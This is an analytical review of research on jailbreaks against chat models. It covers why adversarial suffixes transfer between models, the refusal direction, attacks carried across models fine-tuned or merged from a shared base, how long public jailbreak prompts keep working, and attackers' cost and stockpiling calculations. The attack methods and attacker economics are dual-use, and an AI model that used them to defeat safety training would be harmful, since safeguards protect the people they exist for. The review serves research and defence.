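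The original title is also confusing because it uses "universal" to mean success across models. The suffixes carried over very well to new requests on models with only supervised fine-tuning. Meade and colleagues computed suffixes on 25 requests and tested them on 25 new ones from the same collection and on four other collections, including one about hate speech. On the four models of this type that they examined most closely, the suffixes increased harmful replies more on the 25 new requests than on the original 25. The suffixes worked somewhat less well on one of the other collections.

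Ordinary safety tests would not have revealed this weakness. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a base version of Llama 2 on replies from Llama2-7B-Chat. The resulting model gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of requests across five collections, compared with 1.0% for a preference-optimized Starling model. Yet GCG found effective suffixes for the fine-tuned model within the first few steps, so copying the refusals had not given it Llama2-7B-Chat's resistance to attack.

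### Explanations based on shared data and shared features

The first explanation for transfer is that the surrogate learned from the same text as the target, or from the target itself, as Vicuna did from ChatGPT. Attacks on image models transfer better between a model and its imitations than between independent models. This would explain why GPT-3.5 was the easiest commercial target, and why Meade and colleagues could reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5 but not to Llama2 or Gemma.

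This explanation can't be complete, because the suffixes also worked on 66% of requests to PaLM-2 and 48% of those to Claude 1, neither of which had supplied Vicuna's training data. Zou and colleagues proposed testing the idea by making similar imitations of other commercial models. They also tried suffixes computed on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs, and these suffixes had the highest average success across a group of commercial models. But that average doesn't show whether the advantage was greatest on Claude, as it should be if the explanation is right.

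A second explanation is that models come to rely on the same features even when their training data differ. Zou and colleagues cite a theory from image research about "non-robust features", patterns that help a model predict correctly on ordinary inputs but are easy for an attacker to change. If several networks use the same pattern, an attack on it should work on all of them. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues identified a clear example, the words that predicted contradictions, and traced them to the data. Nobody in these studies found an equally specific feature behind the chatbot suffixes.

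Zou and colleagues noticed, however, that some suffixes contained readable fragments that were roughly instructions to begin the reply by agreeing. They had the impression that such fragments were more common when they optimized over several requests and models. Any model that follows instructions might respond to such a fragment, but this explains at most part of the transfer. Stating the instruction plainly got 13.1% of requests past GPT-4 and none past Claude 1, compared with 34.5% and 37.6% for the best single suffixes.

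Gupta and colleagues distinguish attacks on inputs from attacks on internal representations, which is compatible with either explanation. All these models take text as input, so their account allows a suffix to transfer, but it gives no way to tell which suffixes will.

### The refusal direction

Ball and colleagues looked for properties that predict whether a given suffix will work on a given request. They drew on earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who had found a direction in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that is closely linked to refusing. To find it, one runs the model on harmful and on harmless requests and subtracts the average activations:

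v = (average over harmful requests) − (average over harmless requests).

Adding v to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones.

Let b be the activations for a request alone and c those for the request with a suffix. Ball and colleagues measured

- the refusal component of the request, b·v, which is large if the request by itself strongly activates the refusal direction;
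- the push of the suffix, b·v − c·v, which is the amount by which the suffix reduces that component;
- the sideways shift, which is the size of the change from b to c in all directions perpendicular to v.

They also measured how similar two requests were in meaning, in case a suffix made for one request transfers mainly to others like it.

For each of four open models, the team computed 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched a human's on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

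They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each property changes the odds of success when the others stay fixed. The table gives the coefficients, with each property measured in standard deviations. A coefficient of 1 means that increasing the property by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Property | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
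| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Refusal component of the request | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

The push was the best predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request mattered more. Increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen and about 3 on Llama-3.2. The sideways shift had a smaller effect, which raised the odds on some models and lowered them on others. Similarity of meaning explained less than 5% of the variation on every model, so suffixes are not restricted to requests resembling the one they were made for.

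A model that complies has not refused, so its activations would probably show less of the refusal direction whatever made it comply. To test whether pushing activations away from that direction helps cause compliance, Ball and colleagues changed the suffix search on Llama-3.2 to also reward this push. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell below the original rate at the two strongest. In a much smaller test, rewarding the sideways shift instead raised the success rate from 1.5% to 2.7% (53 successes, up from 29). These gains support a causal role, although choosing the best of six settings after the fact probably exaggerates them.

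A third test reworded requests to activate the refusal direction more strongly. This made suffixes less successful, as predicted, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2.

Suffixes transferred better from Llama-3.2, the harder model to attack, to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama-3.2. The push again predicted success when suffixes moved from Llama-3.2 to Qwen, but there were too few successes in the other direction to find any pattern. This suggests that a resistant surrogate may be worth the extra one-time effort for an attacker, though one pair of small models is thin evidence for a general rule.

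The refusal direction describes what a successful suffix does inside the target model. Each model has its own activations and its own refusal direction v, so this doesn't explain why a suffix found on one model should push a different model away from refusal. Explaining that transfer still requires shared data or shared features.

The results also complicate the division Meade and colleagues drew. Qwen's developers had used preference optimization, but suffixes transferred between requests more readily on Qwen than on any of the other three models, including Vicuna, which had only supervised fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 had also gone through preference training and was the easiest commercial target in 2023. Preference optimization evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to suffixes. Llama2 and Gemma may be robust because of how much safety training they received or because of what it contained, but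 neither study separates these possibilities.

### Suffixes against newer models

None of these studies tested a model released after 2024, so they report no success rates for the leading systems of 2025 and 2026. They do provide separate evidence about the original strings and the search method.

The original suffixes are probably of little use now. Zou and colleagues sent their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and expected the published suffixes to stop working. They already transferred poorly to the most resistant models of 2023, and Meade and colleagues found little transfer to GPT-4 a year later. When the success rate is near zero, an attacker needs many attempts for each success, even with a suffix copied for free.

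The method is harder to dismiss because an attacker can rerun the search on any model with public weights. Ball and colleagues reran it on two models from 2024, and their suffixes succeeded often on Qwen-2.5 but very rarely on Llama-3.2. Both models are small, and the team computed each suffix for a single request, so the success rates don't show what a search over many requests would achieve.

Developers can also use the search in training. *HarmBench* introduced an efficient form of adversarial training, which trains a model to refuse requests that carry newly computed attacks, and reported the best resistance to GCG of any defence at the time. As with images, such a result shows resistance to the attack used in training, but an attacker may use a different search or run a longer one.

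## One attack against many models: multi-target bounds and families of fine-tuned models

Many companies build products by fine-tuning a model whose weights are public. An attacker can run a suffix search on the public model and try the results on every product built from it, including those whose fine-tuned weights are private. How much the attacker gains depends on whether breaking any one of the products is enough or it has to be a particular one. Cryptographers have analyzed this difference for secret keys.

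### One guess checked against many keys

Suppose that a cipher has N possible keys and that each of U users has picked one at random. An attacker tries T keys and can check each trial against all the users at once. A trial matches somebody's key with probability of about U/N, so the chance of finding at least one key is

1 − (1 − U/N)^T ≈ UT/N,

where the approximation holds while UT/N is small. When UT equals N, the chance is about 63%.

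Bernstein's 80-bit cipher with a million users is one example, and *How to decrypt or even substitute DES-encrypted messages in 2^28 steps* (Biham, 2003) gives another. DES has 2^56 keys. The attacker needs the same known text, such as a standard message header, encrypted under many of them, and stores the encrypted versions in a sorted table. They then encrypt the text under one trial key after another and look up each result. With 2^28 entries (about 268 million), roughly 2^28 trials should produce a match, whereas finding one chosen user's key can take 2^56.

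A larger table reduces the number of trials, but the attacker has to collect its entries. If an entry and a trial take equal effort, the total T + U is smallest when both are √N. Biham concludes that a cipher that encrypts each block separately can't be stronger, in theory, than the square root of its number of keys. For triple-DES with 168-bit keys, the limit is 2^84. He adds that the attacker may recover some keys while people are still using them, and could then replace a message with a more profitable one, such as a bank transfer.

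The attacker can't choose whose key the attack finds. If the attacker wants one particular bank's key, U is 1, and the other 268 million entries are useless.

### Security proofs for many users

A security proof usually considers a single user, but a system that is safe for one user may not be safe for several. In basic RSA encryption with exponent 3, the sender cubes the message and sends the remainder after dividing by the recipient's public number. If the message 14 goes to three recipients with the toy public numbers 33, 85 and 46, the cube is 2,744 and the remainders are 5, 24 and 30. Only one number below 33 × 85 × 46 = 129,030 leaves those three remainders, so an eavesdropper can work out 2,744 and take its cube root to get the message. With realistic key sizes, nobody knows a practical way to recover the message from only one remainder.

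Bellare, Boldyreva and Micali (2000), in *Public-Key Encryption in a Multi-user Setting*, proved that a stronger definition of security rules out such attacks. An attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and has to tell which it was. The attacker's advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for always being right. With many users, the attacker may submit as many as q pairs of messages to each of U users, who all encrypt the first message of every pair or all encrypt the second. If A₁ is the greatest advantage that anyone can achieve against one user in a given time, and A_U the greatest against all the users in about the same time, then

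A_U ≤ qU × A₁.

The factor comes from counting how many encryptions have to change. At first, every user encrypts the first message of each pair. We then switch the encryptions to the second message one at a time, which takes at most qU switches. An attacker who can tell the beginning from the end with some advantage must detect at least one of the switches with at least 1/(qU) of that advantage, and detecting a single switch is an attack on a single user.

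If a million users each encrypt a thousand messages, qU is about 2^30, so a guarantee of 2^-60 for one user weakens to 2^-30 for the whole system. Bellare and colleagues also proved that no general theorem can do better, because some secure schemes lose the full factor of qU. But El Gamal encryption, which is based on Diffie-Hellman, loses almost nothing as users and messages increase, because one can convert a single hard problem into many equally hard ones. For the Cramer-Shoup scheme, the loss depends on q but not on U.

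The El Gamal result is consistent with Logjam. It limits the chance that an attacker defeats any user at all, but doesn't address the computation needed to defeat a second user once the attacker has done the precomputation for a shared prime.

A factor of U in a proof may correspond to a real attack, as Biham's does, or only to a weakness in the proof. Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar (2011), in *Another Look at Tightness*, questioned the practical value of proofs that lose such factors, and found attacks on authenticated encryption and disk encryption that arise when there are many users. If attackers can also expose some users' keys and then attack the rest, proofs usually lost a factor equal to the number of users. Bellare, Riepel and colleagues (2024), in *Count Corruptions, Not Users*, reduced this to the number of exposed keys, so with a million users and a hundred exposed keys, the factor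 falls from a million to a hundred.

### Any model or a particular model

Somebody who wants help writing malware can use any chatbot that complies. Somebody who wants a bank's chatbot to reveal customer data has to attack that chatbot. Let p be the probability that an attack works on a model. Against one particular model, the chance of success is p. Against U models, each resists with probability 1 − p, and if their failures are independent they all resist with probability (1 − p)^U. The chance that at least one falls is therefore

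1 − (1 − p)^U,

or roughly Up while that is small. With p = 2% and 50 models, it is 63.6%.

Real models aren't equally strong, and an attacker who needs only one will look for the weakest. If nine models each fall with probability 1% and a tenth with probability 40%, the chance that at least one falls is 45%, nearly all of it due to the tenth. (The flagship models of 2026 also differ widely in robustness.)

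Models with a common origin may also fail together. The table compares three arrangements of 50 models. In all three, a given attack has a 2% chance of succeeding against each model.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one falls | Average number that fall when any does |
|---|---|---|
| 50 independent models | 63.6% | 1.6 |
| Five independent families of ten identical models | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| 50 identical models | 2.0% | 50 |

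In every row, the two figures multiply to one, because an attack defeats 50 × 2% = 1 model on average, however the failures are correlated. Correlation makes a success rarer and proportionally more damaging. This can happen even if the models aren't identical. Suppose some attacks are stronger than others, so an attack's success rate P varies around an average of p. The chance that all the models resist is then the average of (1 − P)^U, which is at least (1 − p)^U because this function is convex in P.

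The 2% in the last row gives little protection if the attacker has a copy of the model. They can test candidate attacks in private until one works, which takes 50 candidates on average, and then use it on all 50 products without a visible failure. Against independent models, the same 50 candidates also produce 50 successes on average, but the attacker has to make 2,500 attempts on live systems to get them. The computation per success is the same, but when the models are correlated, the attacker avoids the failed live attempts, which cost money and may alert a defender.

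### Models fine-tuned from the same base

A descendant of a public model differs from the original because its developer has trained it further. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured how well an attack still works after that training. They took eight open models with 7 to 13 billion weights and fine-tuned each separately on five datasets of general instructions, programming and mathematics, producing 40 target models. They call the original eight "pretrained", but all were chat models whose developers had already trained them to refuse harmful requests.

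In their scenario, the attacker has the base model's weights and knows that the target is derived from it, but can't query the target and doesn't know its training data. The team computed a separate prompt for each of 100 harmful requests. They counted a transfer as successful only if the prompt worked on both the base and the target.

The table gives the average percentage success rate on the five descendants of each base model. The second column shows results for GCG, the search devised by Zou and colleagues, run directly on the descendants. The third shows results for GCG run only on the base. The last shows results for a stronger attack by Tan and colleagues, which favours prompts that look likely to still work after fine-tuning.

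| Base model | GCG on the target itself | GCG on the base | Stronger attack on the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4 | 24.4 | 69.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.6 | 9.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8 | 12.4 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8 | 17.2 | 89.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4 | 17.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0 | 30.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0 | 24.4 | 67.2 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2 | 39.6 | 85.6 |

Plain GCG succeeded 22% of the time on average when the attacker had only the base model, and 50% when the attacker had the target's weights. The stronger attack reached 76% without the target's weights. Some of that success is due to the weakness of the models, since AutoDAN, an older attack also computed on the base model, already succeeded 78.6% of the time on models fine-tuned from DeepSeek.

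Fine-tuning alone can weaken a model's refusals, which would make any attack seem to transfer. Tan and colleagues checked for this by sending the requests without an attack, and both the base models and their fine-tuned versions almost always refused.

They also tested whether the attacks worked because of shared ancestry. GCG prompts computed on a target's own base model did significantly better than those computed on unrelated bases. Prompts computed on Llama-2-7B together with Vicuna showed this most clearly. They worked 40.2% of the time on descendants of Llama-2-7B but between 0.6% and 21.8% of the time on the other seven families, with the lowest rate on the Llama-2-13B family. Meade and colleagues had likewise found no transfer between the 7B and 13B versions, so a shared name and developer are evidently not enough for an attack to transfer.

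Ancestry explains less of the stronger attack's success. The attack often worked on more than 60% of requests even when the team computed it on the wrong base, and prompts computed on Qwen-7B worked better on a descendant of DeepSeek-7B than on a descendant of Qwen-7B. A target's own base was usually the best choice, but an attacker who guessed the ancestry wrongly would still have achieved some of the 76%.

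Tan and colleagues trace this inherited vulnerability to the model's internal activations. Given only the base model's activations, a simple classifier could predict whether a prompt would work on a model fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B with about 75% accuracy or better, even when that model was fine-tuned for mathematics and the classifier's training examples came from models that weren't. They suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the arrangement of these activations largely intact. If so, two models fine-tuned from the same base may have nearly the same refusal direction, which would help explain why a suffix that works on one also works on the other.

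Another of the team's experiments is harder to explain this way. Before fine-tuning, they reordered and rescaled some of the base model's weights without changing its outputs. On four families, the stronger attack's success rate fell from 67–89% to 18–31%. But a prompt that works on the base works equally well on the altered copy, and the order of the units in a layer shouldn't affect what fine-tuning does to them. Any real effect presumably comes from the rescaling, which can change how fine-tuning changes the model.

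The weakness persisted after several other modifications. Extra preference training lowered the stronger attack's success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, and storing the weights at lower precision changed it little. The rate was 52% to 64% on two models with 70 billion weights, although the team fine-tuned these with a light method that doesn't change the original weights.

All the targets were similar to their base models. In the main experiments, each was fine-tuned for only one pass over its new data, which took about 45 minutes on eight processors for a 7B model. The team reports similar results with other settings, but a company may train its product for much longer and add filters. Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks transferred between nearly identical models but became less effective with further training, so success rates are likely to be lower on models that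 differ more from their base.

The percentages also don't measure how often one prompt works on every model in a family. GCG prompts computed on Llama-2-7B worked on its five descendants at rates between 21% and 27%. About a fifth of the prompts would work on all five if the same ones succeeded each time, but fewer than one in a thousand would if the successes were independent. For the stronger attack, the team computed new prompts for each target, using the other four descendants. Those results show that an attack can succeed on an unseen descendant, but they don't show that a single prompt works on all five.

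### Merged models

Developers can also combine several fine-tuned models without any further training. In the simplest method, they take the difference between each fine-tuned model's weights and the base's, and add a mixture of these differences back to the base:

merged = base + α₁(model₁ − base) + α₂(model₂ − base) + …

Developers can produce a large family of merged models by varying which models they merge and the coefficients α. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) searches for suffixes that work throughout such a family when the attacker knows the base model but not which models the developer merged or how. The search optimizes each suffix against the merged model on which it is currently least effective.

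The team used six of the same bases and the same five datasets. For each base, they merged three of the fine-tuned models to make the attacker's surrogate and the other two to make the target, then averaged the results over all ten ways of dividing the five models. Success rates ranged from 61.3% on the Llama-2-13B family to 89.1% on DeepSeek's. Without an attack, none of the merged models complied with any request. Plain GCG prompts computed on the base succeeded 11.0% to 23.5% of the time, but the comparison favours the new attack because it had merged models as surrogates.

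In another test, the target's developer used one of six merging methods, while the attacker always used the simple formula above. The success rate stayed between 56.6% and 69.3%, so the attacker doesn't need to guess the method.

The suffixes worked much less often when Zhe and colleagues tried them on merged models with a different base. This supports the view that the weakness comes from the base, and contrasts with the strong transfer between families in the earlier study. The new suffixes may depend more on their family because the search optimizes them against one family's variations. The two studies share authors, models and datasets, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

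### The monoculture argument

A farmer who plants a single variety can lose the whole crop to one disease. By the same reasoning, Geer and co-authors argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft's dominance left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks. Tan and colleagues make a similar argument about popular base models, and warn that a weakness in one may extend to products that don't exist yet. Economists and computer scientists also use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when no attacker is involved. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that employers who all rank applicants with the same algorithm can make worse hires overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives.

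The argument is strongest when the worst outcome is every model failing at once. When a single failure is enough to do the harm, the table of 50 models supports the opposite conclusion. If an attacker needs only one chatbot to help write malware, 50 independent chatbots provide 50 separate chances, and society might be safer with one good model that everyone uses. A shared base can also justify spending more on its security than 50 small developers could afford between them.

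But developers can't easily repair a base model after releasing it. An improved version protects only products rebuilt from it, and the old weights remain available to attackers. Apache's shared prime was still widely used after ten years, and replacing a prime is far less work than fine-tuning a product again.

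## How long shared jailbreak prompts keep working

Unlike a developer that has released its model's weights, a company that runs a chatbot only on its own servers can stop an attack from working at any time by changing the model or blocking a known prompt. The best evidence of how soon this happens comes from jailbreak prompts that people write by hand and share publicly, because researchers can collect them with their posting dates.

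### Jailbreaks posted in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord chat servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They counted 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way or posted them in a jailbreak forum.

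An earlier version of the study covered only 666 jailbreaks, and other publications took their figures from it. For example, *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) repeats the earlier version's finding that jailbreaks were getting shorter, although they got longer over the full year.

Most contributors seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79% did so only once, while 28 continued sharing them for more than 100 days. To track how prompts spread, Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups with similar wording. Groups with fewer than nine prompts circulated for an average of 42 days and reached about two sources, compared with 208 days and seven sources for the 11 larger groups. Prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first, and on websites about 23 days later.

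These periods run from the first posting to the last, so they don't show how long a prompt worked. People may keep sharing a prompt that has stopped working, or lose interest in one that still works. Three of the large groups were still spreading when the collection ended in December 2023, so their true periods are longer. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) uses about two million real conversations, which are better evidence of actual use. However, it examines how complex jailbreaks are, not how long they last.

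Shen and colleagues combined 55 prompts, five from each large group, with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, and the best one 99.8%. The model answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, because it rarely refused some subjects the policy covered, such as political lobbying and legal advice. On questions about illegal activity, the jailbreaks raised the success rate from 5% to 52%.

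Five of the prompts succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. Those 240 days measure how long people could find the prompt, not how long it kept working. The success rates were measured on versions of the models released in March.

### The same prompts on later versions

Shen and colleagues also ran the prompts, along with 129 from the smaller groups, on two later versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives success rates in percent.

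| Version (2023) | No jailbreak | Large groups, average | Large groups, best prompt | Small groups, average | Small groups, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 | 64.4 | 100 |
| June 13 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 | 61.4 | 100 |
| November 6 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 | 16.2 | 86.7 |

The prompts' success rate barely fell in the 104 days between the first two versions. Over the next 146 days, the success rate of the large groups fell by 85%. The November version was less likely to answer a question inside a well-known jailbreak than the same question asked plainly. It refused to add 1 and 1 when the request was placed inside one of the prompts that no longer worked, so Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognized those prompts. Three prompts from the small groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

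In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the jailbreak with the most votes on JailbreakChat, a public site where users rated jailbreaks, on the March and June versions of two models. They tried it with 100 sensitive questions and judged the replies by hand. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered.

| Model | Plain question, March | Plain question, June | With jailbreak, March | With jailbreak, June |
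|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 | 5 | 78 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8 | 100 | 96 |

On GPT-3.5 the jailbreak worked almost as well in June as in March, which agrees with the larger study. On GPT-4 its success rate fell by more than half, but the model also answered far fewer questions asked without the jailbreak, so OpenAI had probably made GPT-4 stricter in general instead of blocking this prompt. The November change to GPT-3.5 looks different, because the jailbreaks stopped working while the answers to questions asked without them stayed the same.

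### Newer evidence

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tracked the popularity of 76 prompts across 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, and added jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection. The most popular prompts changed over the year. A jailbreak detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The paper's data end in December 2023, earlier than its date suggests, and they show how detectors age rather than how long prompts keep working on a chatbot. Most of the jailbreak examples were drawn at random, weighted by votes, and each prompt enters the data on the day its votes peaked. According to Shen and colleagues, the site stopped updating after May 2023, so some of the later turnover probably reflects changing votes on old prompts. Still, a detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks after nine months, which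 suggests that people changed the wording much faster than the underlying style.

The results of two tests on more recent models seem to conflict. *JailMeter* (2026) re-ran 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer releases, most clearly within a model family. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, found the opposite for two leading families. They ran the same 726 prompts on two generations of four models, and people rated the replies for harm. The success rate rose from 4–7% on GPT-4o to about 27% on GPT-5, and from under 3% on Claude Sonnet 3.5 to almost 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

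The exact size of these increases is doubtful. The paper's summary gives them as 8% and 10%, which doesn't match its rates for the individual models, and different people rated the replies in the two rounds. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often, so more of their replies could contain something a rater considers harmful. The two results are compatible, because a model can get better at resisting known attacks without getting better at resisting others. Developers can train a new model against published methods, but professional red-teamers wrote the 726 prompts for the study.

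Replacing a model can also disable a jailbreak by accident. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared 3,212 prompts across twelve models, and only 4.7% worked at least 90% of the time on all twelve. In a wider comparison, a jailbreak that was reliable on one model was more likely to be reliable on another if both came from the same base model. A provider that switches to a new base model may therefore disable many old jailbreaks without knowing about them.

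A jailbreak can stop working even if nobody has changed the model. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) re-ran 786 successful jailbreaks on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. All of them worked again when the instructions given to the model stated the original date, but up to 32% failed when only that date was changed. Anyone who saves successful jailbreaks and retries them months later could mistake these failures for evidence that the model had been fixed. The effect is probably too small to explain the collapse on GPT-3.5 in November 2023, but it could easily account for differences of a few points.

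### What a short shelf life costs the attacker

Suppose that a provider blocks a working attack at a constant rate λ per day. The chance that the attack still works after t days is e^(−λt), and its average life is

∫ e^(−λt) dt = 1/λ days,

with the integral running from zero to infinity. An attacker who uses it u times a day can expect u/λ uses, so the one-time cost F comes to Fλ/u per use. Adding the marginal cost m and dividing by the success rate s gives the average cost per success:

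(Fλ/u + m)/s.

If attacks last 100 days on average, about one in ten stops working within 11 days, and its owner pays much more per use than average.

The table uses the same invented prices as before: F = $300, m = $0.05 and s = 0.75.

| Uses a day | One-time cost per use, 100-day life | One-time cost per use, 50-day life | Cost per success, 100-day life | Cost per success, 50-day life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
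| 1 | $3.00 | $6.00 | $4.07 | $8.07 |
| 20 | $0.15 | $0.30 | $0.27 | $0.47 |
| 2,000 | $0.0015 | $0.003 | $0.069 | $0.071 |

Halving a prompt's shelf life always doubles each use's share of the one-time cost. This nearly doubles the cost per success for an occasional user, but raises it by only 3% for someone who runs the attack 2,000 times a day.

The heavy user's advantage depends on the provider not noticing the traffic. Suppose instead that the blocking rate is a + bu, where a covers everything unrelated to the attacker's own use, such as a new model, and b is the chance that any one use leads to a block. The expected number of uses is then

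u/(a + bu),

which can never exceed 1/b. The one-time cost per use is F(a/u + b), so the risk of detection adds Fb to the cost of every use. If one use in 4,000 leads to a block, each use puts a $300 attack at risk to the extent of 7.5 cents, which is more than the 5 cents for the query.

Detection may also rise faster than use. If a provider finds attacks by noticing the same text in two different requests, the number of matching pairs grows roughly with the square of u. The next table gives the expected number of uses under each assumption, with rates chosen so that all three agree at 20 uses a day.

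| Uses a day | Constant blocking rate | Rate rises with use | Rate rises with the square of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 190 | 200 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 2,667 | 1,600 |
| 2,000 | 200,000 | 3,960 | 40 |

In the last column, the attacker's total peaks at 20 uses a day and falls at higher rates. This gives the attacker a reason to ration the attack and keep it private. Once a prompt is public, u includes everyone's uses, and nobody gains much by holding back alone. Shen and colleagues saw people on Discord try to keep their prompts private by asking others not to repost them on public platforms, where they might attract attention. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

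The model's weakest assumption is that the blocking rate is constant. If we treat the falling success rate on GPT-3.5 as a blocking rate, λ was about 0.02% a day from March to June 2023 and 1.3% a day from June to November. The average over the whole period was 0.76% a day, which gives a life of 132 days, but prompts worked until a particular version came out rather than failing steadily at that rate. Someone who finds a jailbreak just after a release can therefore expect to use it many more times than someone who finds one just before the next release.

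### Whether attackers save their best jailbreaks

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay with a small mathematical model, argues that capable attackers may save strong jailbreaks for future models. Attackers already stockpile exploits for software flaws that the vendor hasn't discovered. With jailbreaks, they have another reason to wait, because the next model may be more capable of harmful work. But waiting is risky, since somebody else may find and report the jailbreak, or it may not work on the new model.

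Let h be the half-life of an unused jailbreak and τ the time that model capabilities take to double. The essay assumes that each doubling adds one unit to the value of a working jailbreak, which starts at 1. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ),

and setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative.

Since h/ln 2 is the jailbreak's average life, 1/λ, the attacker should wait only if that average life exceeds the doubling time τ, and should then wait for a time equal to the difference. The essay uses 4.3 months for τ, a figure from METR, an organization that measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete.

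| Half-life | Best wait | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about a day | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 5 years | almost 7 years | 7.8 times |

The last row uses the half-life of a software exploit, which the essay takes from an estimate by Ablon and Bogart. A jailbreak is unlikely to last that long, because it has to work on an entirely new model, possibly with a different base, whereas a software flaw often stays in place through many updates. If a jailbreak lasts 132 days (4.3 months), the average from GPT-3.5, there is nothing to gain by waiting. But that average comes from public prompts, and a secret jailbreak should last longer.

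Jailbreaks are most likely to fail when a new model version arrives, which is a bigger problem for the argument because an attacker gains from waiting only if a better model arrives. At the essay's rate of growth, 146 days of waiting would multiply the value of a working jailbreak by 2.1. The prompts that Shen and colleagues tested kept only 15% of their success rate between June and November 2023, so a better model would have had to be worth 6.5 times as much to make up for the loss. Between March and June, the prompts kept 98% of their success rate, so an attacker would have gained by waiting.

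The model also assumes that an attacker must either use a jailbreak or save it. An attacker who uses one quietly may be able to do both. In the example where more use makes blocking more likely, one use a day shortens the jailbreak's average life only from 200 days to 190.

Direct evidence of stockpiling is scarce. People on Discord asked for secrecy to protect their prompts, but they were using those prompts at the time. The most prolific account in the collection, which shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models instead of saving them. But these were mostly hobbyists, and the essay is about well-funded groups. Some of those groups may not bother with jailbreaks until models are good enough for their purposes.

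The claim that later models make a jailbreak more valuable has better support. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how much worse models perform on five benchmarks when jailbroken, using 28 jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 30% to 40% of its performance on average. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost 0% to 25% when allowed to reason at length. An attacker who jailbreaks the more capable model therefore gets a better model that also keeps more of its performance.

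The essay acknowledges that its argument assumes attackers who plan ahead and providers who keep improving their safeguards, and that the value of misuse might level off or grow faster than the model supposes. The argument is also hard to refute, since an absence of strong attacks could mean that attackers are saving them or that they have none. A partial test would be to run each newly discovered jailbreak on older versions of the same model. A jailbreak saved for a year should usually work on the versions from that year, but a new one might work on them too, so only a failure would tell us much about whether the jailbreak had been saved.

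### Estimates from public prompts

A tester who runs last year's public jailbreaks on this year's model learns mainly whether the provider has dealt with those jailbreaks. On the November version of GPT-3.5, the well-known prompts succeeded 10% of the time, or about once every ten queries. An attacker who had found the best of the obscure prompts needed fewer than 1.2 queries per success. Since attackers can choose their prompt, the best prompt's success rate is a better guide to how many queries an attack takes than the average rate, provided that somebody has retested that prompt on new questions to rule out luck.

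Public collections can also make a model look weaker than it is. Many prompts are included because they worked for someone once, and the experiment with dates shows how easily such successes disappear. Some apparent successes may also not be due to the jailbreak, as with the 41% of questions that GPT-3.5 answered without one.

A private jailbreak prompt that its owner uses sparingly probably keeps working longer than a public one, because publishing a prompt increases its use and the chance that the provider reads it where it was posted. Nobody can estimate how much longer from public collections. If the stockpiling argument is even partly right, the attacks missing from those collections are also the strongest ones. Testers can reduce this problem by having skilled people write new attacks for each model, but they pay F again each time.

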